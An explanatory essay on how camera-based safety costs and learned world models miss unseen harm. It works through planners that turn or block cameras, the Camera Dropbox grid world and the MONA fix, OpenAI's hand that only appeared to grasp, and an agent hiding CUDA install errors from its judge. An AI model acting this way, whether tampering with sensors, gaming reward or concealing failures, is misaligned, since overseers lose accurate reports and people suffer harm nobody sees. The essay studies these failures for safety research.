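# Safety costs computed from camera observations, and the harms they miss

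## How a safety cost is computed from camera images

A safety cost is a number that a robot or other planning agent assigns to a situation or a plan. It is high if the plan does harm and low if it does not. Engineers used to compute it from quantities they picked by hand, such as the distance between a robot arm and the nearest obstacle, and for many machines they still do. This works when somebody can list and measure the relevant quantities, but much less well for a bag that might tear or a kitchen nobody has modelled. Robotics groups have therefore begun to let neural networks learn their own description of a scene from camera images, and to compute the cost from that description.

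A safety cost computed from camera images can be low either because nothing bad happened or because something bad happened that did not affect the computed value. A search for the lowest-cost plan treats both cases alike, and sometimes the plan it selects does damage that the camera will not record.

### From the room to the number

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) defines the state of the world in the way usual in robotics, as the quantities needed to predict how a system, or its reward, will develop. For a robot crossing a living room, the state includes the robot's position and speed, where the furniture stands, and whether the vase on the side table is whole. The robot has no direct access to the state. It has only an observation, which is whatever its sensors deliver at one moment, here a camera image.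 Facts that the current observation does not show are called hidden state. When observations do not determine the state, as is normal for any system with a camera, engineers call this partial observability.

An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the camera image into a latent, a long list of numbers that represents what the image showed. A world model then predicts how the latent will change if the robot acts in a certain way. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. In practice, the model uses the latent in place of the actual state, and the two can differ. Feeding each prediction back into the model produces a rollout, a sequence of future latents for a planned series of actions. A function called a readout then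 turns a latent into a cost or a verdict of safe or unsafe.

The system in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) shows how these parts fit together, though its cost is unrelated to safety. Its video encoder learned by predicting the missing parts of clips. JEPA stands for joint embedding predictive architecture, because the network predicts latents rather than pixels. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the encoder was trained on more than a million hours of internet video, and a model of this type learns which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant instead of reconstructing every detail.

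The developers then froze the encoder and trained a second network, the predictor, on top of it, using just under 62 hours of footage of a table-top robot arm that people steered by remote control. They named the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". Each training clip lasts four seconds and holds 16 frames. The encoder turns each frame separately into a latent, a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,408 numbers per cell, or about 360,000 numbers in all. The predictor receives the latents up to a given frame, the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand, and the hand's next movement, and it predicts the latent of the following frame. Training reduces the sum of absolute differences between that prediction and the latent of the frame the camera recorded, plus the same error when the predictor runs for two steps on its own output.

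To put the arm to work, an operator supplies a picture of the desired end result. The planner then looks for the sequence of actions that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $z_k$ is the latent of the current image, $s_k$ is the pose of the hand, and $z_g$ is the latent of the goal image. $P$ is the latent that the model predicts after $T$ imagined actions. The double bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two latents. So the cost of a plan is the distance between its predicted latent and the goal latent.

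The planner searches by trial and error, using the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch of random action sequences from bell curves centred on zero and runs the predictor on each. It keeps the few sequences whose predicted latents come closest to the goal, moves and narrows the bell curves to fit them, and draws again. After several rounds, it takes the centres of the final curves as its plan. The arm carries out only the first action, then the camera takes a new image and the search starts over.

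This cost has no term for harm. It offers a little protection by accident, because a broken vase in view makes the final image differ from a goal image that shows the vase whole. But the formula compares only the last predicted latent with the goal, so anything that happens on the way counts only if it is still visible at the end. Even then, a small object fills few of the 256 cells. The rollout also starts from the current image alone, so $z_k$ does not contain a vase that was in view three seconds ago but is out of view now.

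### Adding a verdict on safety

The safety cost comes from an added readout trained for that purpose. Kim and colleagues describe the common method. They use recorded robot runs in which every moment is labeled safe or unsafe, and train a classifier $\ell(z)$ on the latents to give positive outputs for safe moments and negative outputs for unsafe ones. A run counts as safe if its lowest output is at least zero. Taking the minimum is stricter than adding up the outputs, because safe moments cannot make up for an unsafe one.

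With the classifier in place, engineers can build a safety filter, a component that checks each action the robot's ordinary controller proposes and substitutes a fallback when it predicts harm. In the variant called model-predictive shielding, the world model imagines the next several steps under the ordinary controller, and the classifier gives a failure probability for each imagined latent. If the highest of these stays below a threshold, the robot goes ahead, and otherwise it switches to a backup plan that somebody designed beforehand. A second variant, least-restrictive filtering, learns a value for every combination of latent and action:

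$$Q(z,a) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next latent. This is the worst classifier output the robot will meet from now on if it takes action $a$ and afterwards does its best to stay safe. When the value for the proposed action is at or below a threshold, the filter overrides it with the action of highest value.

The safety cost depends on the labels. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of filter and state explicitly that their labels mark failures visible in an observation, such as the spilled contents of a bag. A failure that no image shows is therefore labeled "no failure" in the training data, and a classifier that reproduces its labels perfectly will also classify it as "no failure".

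The new element in their paper depends on images even more obviously. A user can give the filter a photograph of something to avoid, and the filter treats any latent that resembles the photograph's latent closely enough as a failure. An extra network first maps both latents into a form where resemblance better matches what people mean by a similar failure. Agrawal and colleagues set the threshold with a statistical procedure called conformal prediction, using pairs of latents that people have labelled as similar, so that the filter catches failures with at least a chosen probability. This guarantee covers the similarity measure. Extending it to the value function, which decides when the filter steps in, requires the further assumption that approximation errors are marginal. In either case, harm is defined as resemblance to the photograph, so nothing counts as harm when the camera points at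 the wall.

### LeCun's guardrails

In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed planning against predicted costs as a design for intelligent machines in general. An actor module proposes a series of actions, a predictor computes the states that would follow, and a cost module scores each state. The actor revises the actions until the total cost is low, then sends the first one or first few to the machinery. Slides by LeCun (2022) for a colloquium in April of that year show the same loop. The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost, which LeCun labels immutable, holds "hard-wired drives and behaviors". The other part is trainable and learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost.

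In talks since then LeCun has called the approach objective-driven AI, and has described some of the fixed costs as guardrails: terms that penalise harmful outcomes whatever the task happens to be. Written out, the planner minimises

$$\sum_t \Big[ C_{\text{task}}(\hat z_t) + \sum_i C_{\text{guard},i}(\hat z_t) \Big]$$

over all action sequences, with $\hat z_t$ the predicted latent at step $t$.

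Yann LeCun's claim for the design has hardly changed. A forum post titled *yann lecun on agi and ai safety* reports that he told an MIT audience the design would make AI safe and steerable. In a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he called objective-driven systems with built-in guardrails safe by construction, and compared making them safe to making aeroplanes safe. A talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?* describes such systems as "controllable and safe by design", unlike language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. His company AMI Labs describes agents that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails".

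In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that recent security incidents involving AI agents had mainly exposed defects in existing protections, and that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). A Korean report on the same event, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* by 박 (2026), adds that he described AI development under proper safety standards as safer than building jets.

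An agent built this way checks every option it considers against the same costs while planning, whereas fine-tuning only makes a bad answer less likely. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that he cannot understand how anyone thinks of building agents that can't predict the results of their actions. If the predictions and costs are right and the penalties are large enough, a planner that minimises the total cost will avoid a harmful plan whenever a harmless one is available.

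*LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* grants that the architecture may lead to machines that are "controllable and steerable", as LeCun's 2022 paper promises, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost module. Even if that problem were solved, another would remain. In LeCun's diagrams, the cost is a function of the state, $s$, and in a machine that runs on cameras, $s$ is whatever the encoder and predictor produced. "Safe by construction" is then a claim about predicted latents, and it applies to the machine's surroundings only to the extent that harm there changes those latents.

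### Four places where a harm can drop out

Write $o$ for the camera image, $E$ for the encoder, $P$ for the predictor and $\ell$ for the readout. The verdict on a plan $a$ is then

$$\ell\big(P(a;\, E(o))\big)$$

and the harm has to survive every step on the way out of these brackets.

Information about a hazard may never enter the computation because the sensor does not register it. For example, a hot pan and a cold one can look the same to a colour camera. If two rooms produce the same image, they also produce the same latent, prediction and cost, even if they differ behind the sofa. Training the later stages cannot change this. Only another sensor, or an earlier image that showed the difference, can help.

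The encoder may discard a detail that matters for safety, so that two images that differ in that detail get latents that are identical or too similar for later steps to distinguish. Encoders are partly meant to discard detail. AMI Labs describes its representations as "ignoring unpredictable details", which seems right for the flicker of leaves outside a window. But a crack in a gas hose is also small and hard to predict, and a safe robot needs a representation that keeps it. In V-JEPA 2-AC, the encoder also stays frozen while the predictor learns about the robot, so this training can't restore a detail that the encoder learned to discard during pretraining on internet video.

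Or the predictor forgets it. The current latent may contain the vase, and the predicted latents may lose it once it leaves the frame. The way *V-JEPA 2* trains its predictor gives only a weak incentive to prevent this. The target is always the encoding of the next image, and as long as the vase is out of the picture the error is much the same whether or not the predictor keeps track of it. Keeping track pays off only if the vase comes back into view within the same four-second clip. The exercise in which the predictor runs on its own output covers two steps, which is half a second of video. (Researchers have since measured how much V-JEPA 2 retains of objects that pass out of sight.)

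Finally, the readout may give the wrong cost even when the latent contains all the information it needs. For example, the training runs may have included shattered vases but none lying on its side with a chipped rim. A planner makes such errors more serious than they appear in a test on recorded data. It compares many candidate plans and returns the one with the lowest score, so plans whose harm the readout underestimates are more likely than average to be chosen.

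### Hiding a harm and merely missing it

Most of these gaps have nothing to do with the agent's goal. A camera fixed to one side of a table does not record what stands behind a large box. If the arm knocks over a cup there while taking its usual route, the safety cost does not count it. This fault may be dangerous, but the agent is not exploiting it, because the arm would have taken the same route without any safety cost.

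In other cases, a plan has a lower cost because the camera misses the damage. The agent may block the view by putting an object or its own arm between the camera and the damage. It may turn the camera away, if the camera can move. Or it may carry a fragile object out of the camera's view before handling it roughly. Blocking the view and turning the camera away are forms of sensor tampering because they change how the image relates to the facts that the cost should track, whereas acting out of frame leaves the camera as it was. The available options depend on the hardware. V-JEPA 2-AC controls an arm with a fixed camera beside it, so it cannot turn the camera away, but it can block the view with the arm.

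None of this requires an intention to deceive, because the search returns whichever sequence of actions has the lowest cost. At least in simulation, a fairly clean way to test whether the safety cost is responsible is to plan the same task again without the penalty for damage. If the agent no longer turns the camera, the penalty was the reason it did so before, but if it still turns the camera, the gap was only a blind spot.

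### The vase, with numbers

Suppose the robot has to cross the living room, and breaking the vase has a cost of 10. Plan A is a slow route that keeps the vase in view and cannot harm it, with a time cost of 2. Plan B is a short cut past the side table that also keeps the vase in view. It has a time cost of 1 and breaks the vase half the time. Plan C is the same short cut with the camera turned away, which raises the time cost to 1.2.

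Under a cost that counts visible damage, plan A scores 2 and plan B scores 6 (1 plus half of 10). Plan C scores 1.2 because no image along the way will contain a broken vase, so the planner picks C.

When the test switches the penalty off, the scores become 2, 1 and 1.2, and the planner picks B. Turning the camera takes extra time, so the planner does it only when there is a penalty to avoid. With this guardrail, the vase breaks as often as it would without one, the robot takes slightly longer, and anyone watching the camera feed no longer finds out that the vase broke.

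Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 does not help, because plan B then scores 501 and plan C still scores 1.2. Turning the guardrail into an absolute rule ("no plan may contain visible damage") does not help either, since that removes B and leaves C as the lowest-scoring plan that obeys the rule. The heavier penalty also increases how much the agent gains by looking away instead of taking the short cut in full view, from 4.8 to 499.8.

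The obvious repair is to charge the robot for the broken vase whether or not the camera shows it. For this the robot needs some representation of things it cannot currently observe, and the classical one is a belief state: a summary of past observations and actions that gives a probability for each possible hidden state. The standard way to keep it up to date is the Bayes filter. With $w$ for a possible state of the world and $b(w)$ for its probability, taking action $a$ and then receiving the image $o$ gives

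$$b'(w') \propto \Pr(o \mid w') \sum_w \Pr(w' \mid w, a)\, b(w)$$

The sum on the right accounts for the possible effects of the action. The factor in front of it corrects the result using the new image, and the symbol $\propto$ means that we then rescale the numbers so that they add up to one.

On plan C, the robot starts out certain that the vase is whole. After the short cut, its belief is 0.5 whole and 0.5 broken. The next image shows a wall, which is equally likely in either case, so the belief doesn't change. If the robot later turns the camera back, one image will show whether the vase is broken. Until then, the expected damage is 0.5 times 10, and the expected cost of plan C is 6.2. That is 0.2 more than plan B, and the difference comes from turning the camera. The planner now picks plan A.

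| Plan | Chance the vase breaks | Cost of visible damage | Expected cost, hidden vase predicted correctly | Expected cost, unseen vase forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow route | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B: short cut, vase in view | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: short cut, camera turned away | 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

The last column of the table shows what happens if the predictor loses objects that leave the frame. The rule for computing the cost is as good as before, it covers hidden damage, and the planner goes back to C because the predicted latents contain no vase for the rule to apply to. (The idea of computing rewards from beliefs instead of observations has its own literature, and it depends on the beliefs in the same way.)

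Kim and colleagues explain why learned latents are worse off here than the older methods. In classical control, a designer writes down the state variables. The robot may be unsure whether the vase is broken, but "broken" is on the list and can be given a probability, which makes it a known unknown. A learned latent has only the entries that proved useful in training. If the training data never revealed the relevant fact, the latent may have no entry for it, so the robot can't represent its uncertainty about that fact. They call this an unknown unknown. Unknown unknowns seem to me the more worrying case for things like temperature, but not for a vase, which cameras record well.

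How accurate the prediction has to be depends on the costs of the alternatives. Plan C costs 1.2 plus 10 times the predicted chance of a hidden breakage, so it beats plan A, the slow route with a cost of 2, only if that chance is below 0.08. The true chance is 0.5, so even a poor predictor that predicts only a sixth of that would lead the planner to choose the slow route. If the slow route cost 6, the predicted chance would have to be above 0.48. A rough memory for hidden things may therefore be good enough only when the cautious plan adds little cost.

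Chance can also make the computed cost wrong, even when nothing is hidden from the camera. A predictor like that of V-JEPA 2-AC outputs a single latent for each step, and training penalises absolute differences. The output that minimises this error is the median of the possible futures, taken separately for each number in the latent. If the vase breaks in three runs out of ten and a break is charged at 10, the expected charge is 3. But the median future has the vase intact, so a readout applied to it adds nothing for damage. To get the expected charge right, either the model has to represent more than one future, or the readout has to learn to add a charge when a robot is about to brush against the vase.

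A planner can also drop probabilities and assume the worst about whatever the camera does not show. Plan C then scores 1.2 plus 10, or 11.2, and the planner rejects it. But this rule can also reject safe plans. Suppose plan D takes the slow route again, at a time cost of 2, with the camera facing forward so that the robot can see where it is going. The vase is safe but out of view, so plan D scores 12. If the only other choice is plan B, the planner takes B, which scores 6, or 11 if the planner assumes the worst about visible risks as well. It therefore accepts a one-in-two chance of breaking the vase to avoid a route that would have left it unharmed. Planners for road vehicles that allow for hidden traffic face the same trade-off.

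A less crude version assumes the worst state among those the model cannot rule out. If the model can rule out any contact with the side table on the slow route, the worst case for plan D is an intact vase, and the score drops back to 2. But this requires the model to predict what happens to a vase it cannot observe, and the worst-case rule was attractive because it seemed to make that prediction unnecessary.

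## A simulated robot that learns to block the camera

The costs in the vase example are made up, and different costs would have led the planner to a different plan. In a grid world, a simulated board on which a program moves one square at a time, the rules set the costs and anyone can count the moves. *A toy model of the control problem* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a grid world in which a robot gains by blocking a camera. The programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn had suggested such a model so that people could analyse the control of AI systems without loaded words like "autonomy" and "consciousness".

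### Why the second block pays

A robot pushes blocks around a board that has a hole in the bottom right corner. Its designers want one block in the hole. A camera in the bottom left corner points along the bottom row, and a simple program switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a block in the hole.

The robot is trying to maximize a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. It receives 1 at the end of the run for having one or more blocks in the hole, and loses a tiny amount ε with each step. Because the environment is noisy, each block in the hole has only a 0.99 probability of earning the reward. Two blocks raise the probability to 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999, so the second block adds 0.0099 to the expected reward. To gain that, the robot has to get the first block into the hole without the camera showing it.

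The essayist Gwern's *DQN agent in toy control problem* specifies a starting board with 5 rows, 7 columns and 6 blocks. The robot starts in the top right corner with a block directly below it, and the hole is at the bottom of the same column. Moving down three times pushes the block into the hole and ends the run.

A plan that blocks the camera takes eleven moves. The robot pushes the block down until it is one square above the hole, steps to the left and pushes another block into the bottom row, where it cuts off the camera's view. Then the robot goes back, pushes the first block in, walks round the second and pushes that in too. The expected returns (a return is the total reward over a run) are

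$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.99 - 3\varepsilon, \qquad R_{\text{blocking}} = 0.9999 - 11\varepsilon$$

so blocking pays if ε is below 0.0099/8, or about 0.0012. Armstrong's robot goes on to push all six blocks into the hole, but that takes a far smaller ε, because a third block adds only 0.000099.

In the first version of the post, the reward was 1 per block, and a reader asked why anyone would program that when a correct reward was so easy to write. The noise in the revised version makes the mistake more believable. Another objection in the comments was that the designers still left out a penalty for surplus blocks, and that such a penalty would outweigh so small an uncertainty. On this board, a penalty of 0.01 for the second block would indeed be enough, but the designers would have to think of surplus blocks beforehand.

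A program can learn to block the camera even with very little control over the robot. In one of Armstrong's variants, a second program only chooses which block the robot pushes next. It chooses the same block until that block is in front of the camera, then switches to the others, and the outcome is the same.

### Finding the plan by trial and error

Armstrong pointed out that a robot with no model of the camera could still learn the plan by trial and error. Gwern and a programmer called FeepingCreature tested this with a DQN agent, a neural network that estimates from experience how much reward each move will bring. In their version, steps carry no penalty, and each block that enters the hole earns a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.8, because 0.99 made learning much slower. The agent seemed to learn to deliver a block within 3,000 actions, and to push a block into the bottom row first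 by 30,000, though Gwern adds that it is hard to tell what the network is doing. In *AI Risk Demos*, he puts the discovery at perhaps 100,000 trials, but neither that figure nor the 30,000 is a measured rate.

In this version, whether blocking the camera earns more reward also depends on whether the agent is programmed to count rewards from later runs. Over a single run, the eleven-move plan, which blocks the camera, earns 1.6 on average, while the three-move plan, which doesn't block it, earns 0.8. But the board resets after each run, so an agent that counts later runs has good reason to leave the camera alone, since repeating the three-move plan earns 0.27 per move and repeating the eleven-move plan earns only 0.15.

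A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that people would notice the robot's odd behaviour long before it got all six blocks in. Gwern replies that this holds only for learners like DQN, which have to find the plan by chance and repeat it many times. A program that searches ahead in a model of the board could find the plan without ever having blocked the camera. The planners that LeCun proposes, and the one in V-JEPA 2, also search ahead in a model. Gwern also suggests that a longer search could change the behaviour abruptly, for example from good plans after 1,000 rounds of search to bad ones after 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, and he reports no such experiment.

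### Camera Dropbox

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Armstrong's world as Camera Dropbox in *MONA*. The board is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The camera looks along the bottom row from the right. An episode (one run of the task) ends when the camera shows a box going into the hole, or after 50 steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it delivers and loses 0.01 per step.

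The team also defined an ideal reward, which the agent does not observe, of 1 for the first box and minus 1 for every further one. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had likewise scored agents in small simulated worlds on a measure hidden from them.

Suppose one box is in row 3, column 2 and the other is in row 2, column 3, counting from the top left. The agent starts in row 3, column 3. It moves left, pushing the first box into the left-hand column, then moves up, left and down, pushing that box into the hole. The return is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96.

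The agent needs 14 moves to get both boxes in. It pushes the farther box into the left-hand column and the nearer one down into the camera's line of sight. It then pushes the farther box in unseen, followed by the one blocking the view. The return is 2 − 0.14 = 1.86, whereas under the ideal reward it would be −0.14.

The agent's choice depends on how far ahead it looks. Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, which computes the best total reward over the next $M$ moves for every position on the board. In the example, the agent finds nothing to gain if it looks fewer than 4 moves ahead, delivers a single box if it looks 4 to 13 moves ahead, and blocks the camera if it looks 14 or more moves ahead. Looking further ahead also made blocking more common across many starting positions.

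They also trained a neural network on whole episodes with PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the data they released. The network blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent.

That is good evidence that the incentive exists and that ordinary training follows it. But the designers built this board of sixteen squares around a single loophole, so the 91.5 per cent gives no idea how often a robot with a real camera would find such a plan. A real robot may need thousands of small movements to block its camera, and its reward may have other flaws that are easier to exploit. (For that question, accidental cases such as the robot hand that only appeared to grasp are more informative.)

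### Optimising one step at a time

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training credits a move with all the rewards that come after it. Under MONA, the agent learns to choose the move with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval from an overseer:

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \big[\, r(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \,\big]$$

The approval $r^A$ estimates how much the move helps with the rest of the task. In Camera Dropbox, the team computed it from a policy (a rule for choosing moves) that is optimal under the ideal reward. A move's approval is the return this policy would still get from the position the move leads to.

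On the example board, moving left incurs a penalty of 0.01 and leaves the agent three moves from an honest delivery, so it scores −0.01 + 0.97 = 0.96. The blocking plan starts with a move to the right, which leaves the agent five moves from an honest delivery and scores −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. The reward for the second box comes too late to count towards this score, so nothing makes up for the detour. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that the agent has an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. Their proof uses a causal diagram, a tool that other researchers use to analyse tampering.

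An agent can still end up in the wrong place by accident. If it stood behind the blocking box with the first box already in the hole, it would push the second one in, because that push earns 1 at once. Farquhar and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such accidents, but the accidents hardly mattered here. By Heath's reading of the data, PPO with one-step training reached 99.9 per cent intended behaviour and no blocking. When the team started it from a network that always blocked the camera, it unlearned the blocking in about as many steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch.

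MONA reduces performance because it also excludes good plans that the overseer does not understand. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol that baffled top players, who only later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer is unlikely to have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, where they think people can still detect and correct most reward hacking. The agent also performs worse when the overseer's approval is unreliable. As the team added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which brings back some of the danger.

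The experiment's weakest point is that its approval comes from an overseer that can compute the best policy under the ideal reward. Anyone who can do that could train the agent on the ideal reward directly. Heath replaced this perfect overseer with classifiers trained on examples. His best run showed no blocking but only 11.9 per cent intended behaviour, and he notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

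The approval must also not depend on what happened after the move. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model assess loan applications. When they based the approval on the decisions that a frozen model went on to make, the cheating came back. The same would presumably happen if an overseer judged a robot's moves by the camera footage that followed.

### Ending the episode when something blocks the view

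A reader of Armstrong's post suggested ending the episode whenever something blocks the line of sight, which is a much simpler fix. On the example board, the blocking plan would then end at its fifth move with a return of −0.05, and the honest plan would still earn 0.96.

Even on this board, the rule also forbids an honest route. If the agent pushes a box along the bottom row, the box crosses the line of sight before it reaches the hole, so the only honest route left is down the left-hand column. A robot arm working in front of a camera constantly blocks part of the view, so engineers would have to decide how much blocking to allow and for how long.

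In the simulation, the program can look up whether a box stands in the bottom row. A real robot has to infer this from the image, which can look normal even when something is blocking the camera. For example, *environmental goals* describes an AI that puts a TV screen in front of a sensor. The rule also does not address harm outside the camera's view.

An agent can benefit from ending the episode, because it then receives no further penalties. An agent that cannot finish the task in Camera Dropbox loses 0.5 by the fiftieth step, and under the new rule it could avoid most of that loss by blocking the camera early. A robot that has just knocked the vase off balance could cover the lens before the vase hits the floor. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the penalty for a blocked view at least as large as the penalty for the worst harm that could go unpenalized when the episode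 ends early.

Repairs of this kind also come only after the bad behaviour has begun. According to Farquhar and colleagues, they require that somebody notices the behaviour, finds a fix that does not break the agent, and can replace the agent before it does serious damage. Noticing the behaviour is the hard part when the camera is blocked.

### The cleaning robot that closes its eyes

In Armstrong's world and in Camera Dropbox, the camera only controls the off switch, and the robot is rewarded for a box whether or not the camera shows it. The robot that turned its camera away from the vase is closer to the fictional office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). If the cleaning robot is rewarded for not seeing any messes, it might close its eyes, disable its vision, or cover the messes with something it can't see through, instead of cleaning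 them up.

Amodei and colleagues attribute this to partially observed goals, because designers want a clean office but reward what the robot perceives. They note that some reward based on actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, by way of belief states, but that it is often too complicated to use. Capping the reward does not help either, because the robot earns no more by closing its eyes than by cleaning the office, so any cap that allows the reward for cleaning also allows the reward for closing its eyes.

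They also suggest trip wires, which are loopholes that designers deliberately leave open and monitor. For instance, an engineer could put a lens cap within the cleaning robot's reach and stop the robot if it picks up the cap. A sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and use a less obvious trick.

One-step training would help with the vase if turning the camera is a separate step that brings a penalty of 0.2 immediately and avoids the penalty for damage only later. It helps much less with the cleaning robot, and Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot prevent single-step tricks. With five messes in view and a penalty of 1 for each, closing its eyes raises the robot's next reward by 5, while cleaning up one mess raises it by 1. To make the robot favor cleaning, the overseer's approval therefore has to be more than 4 points lower for closing its eyes than for cleaning.

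## A robot hand that only appeared to grasp

Camera Dropbox's loophole was deliberate, but in 2017 researchers at the AI company OpenAI came across one by accident while training a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. OpenAI describes this first-hand in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about work with the safety team at the AI laboratory DeepMind.

The researchers wanted to train agents on tasks whose reward functions are hard to write. Their agent begins by acting at random. From time to time, a person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A program looks for the reward function that best explains these choices, and the agent learns to maximise that function by trial and error. As the behaviour improves, the person compares more pairs of clips, which the program selects because its predictions of the better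 clip are least certain. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers now also use it to train chatbots.

It worked well for some tasks. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. In the grasping task, however, the robot placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, that the people judging the clips had only a single viewpoint.

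Like the robot that turned its camera away from the vase, the hand could do this without intending to deceive anyone. People chose between pictures, so two behaviours that looked alike on the screen tended to earn the same reward. Grasping an object requires the hand to reach the right spot, close around the object and keep hold of it, while appearing to grasp it only requires reaching one of many spots along the line of sight. An agent that starts with random movements will probably find a way to appear to grasp the object first, and after that the reward gives it little reason to try anything else. OpenAI says such policies "trick the evaluators", which fairly describes their effect on people.

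OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for people to judge depth. The post gives no figures on how well this worked. The lines add depth information to the image because a hand near the camera and a hand at the object line up with different parts of them. But the hand can still cover the object, and the lines don't show whether the fingers have closed on the far side or cracked it. Like the repairs to the grid worlds, the lines came after somebody had noticed the trick.

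### A judge who sees part of the state

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes in general terms what RLHF rewards when the judge sees only part of what happened. It mentions the robot hand as an earlier example.

In their model, a run is a sequence of states $\vec s$ with a true return $G(\vec s)$. The judge receives only the observations $\vec O(\vec s)$ and forms a belief $B$ about which run produced them. The judge then rates the run by its expected return under that belief:

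$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s\,'} B\big(\vec s\,' \mid \vec O(\vec s)\big)\, G(\vec s\,')$$

When comparing two runs, the judge is more likely, but not certain, to choose the one with the higher rating. With enough comparisons, ordinary RLHF recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ and treats it as the true return. Let $J$ be the average of $G$ over the runs a policy produces, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over those runs. Training then optimizes for the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, regardless of its $J$.

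The judge can be wrong in two directions, and Lang and colleagues define an error for each:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the truly best policy, its overestimation error $E^+$ is higher on average and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is also higher. It shows *overjustification* if, by the same comparison, its underestimation error $E^-$ is lower on average and its true value $J$ is also lower. An agent that overjustifies gives the judge a more accurate picture but gives up too much true value to do so. The paper's example is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

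Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF selects a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one, the selected policy must show at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. The difference between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ equals the average $E^+$ minus the average $E^-$. The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the optimal one and a lower $J$, so its difference is larger. Its average $E^+$ must therefore be higher than the optimal policy's, or its average $E^-$ must be lower.

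### Hiding an error message

In one worked example, an agent installs software on a user's computer, and the judge reads only the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which always works and earns a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install the CUDA package, which earns 10 if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off. If that installation fails, the log doesn't show it, and the judge's true preferences include an extra penalty of 1 for hiding the failure.

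Suppose the installation works half the time. If a log mentions only the driver, the agent either stopped there, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If the judge assigns equal probability to both, it rates the log −2. It rates an openly reported failure at its actual return of 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding a failure improves the rating by 2.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Value as the judge rates it |
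|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF picks the last policy. Its average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with 0 for the honest installation, so this is deceptive inflation. The agent stops hiding errors only if a judge who reads a log that mentions just the driver puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6. Lang and colleagues trained agents for a range of penalties and levels of suspicion, and the agents switched policies at the threshold given by the formula. The judge in the experiment was also a formula, so the results confirm the algebra but are not evidence about real people.

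Making the judge more suspicious does not always solve the problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so that stopping after the driver is the best choice, with a true value of 1. A judge who is 90 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure rates stopping at −4.4. The same judge rates an open attempt to install CUDA at its true value of −2.5, so RLHF picks the attempt. The agent then runs an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure. No level of suspicion makes RLHF choose to stop here, because an attempt with errors hidden always rates higher than stopping. It produces the same silent log nine times in ten and otherwise gets the full 10.

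Lang and colleagues also show that the gap between true value and rating disappears if the judge knows exactly which policy produced the run and reasons perfectly about it. Such a judge would know that this robot always hovers, whatever the picture showed. But in training, the policy keeps changing, and people learn about it mainly from the clips.

### When the true return can still be recovered

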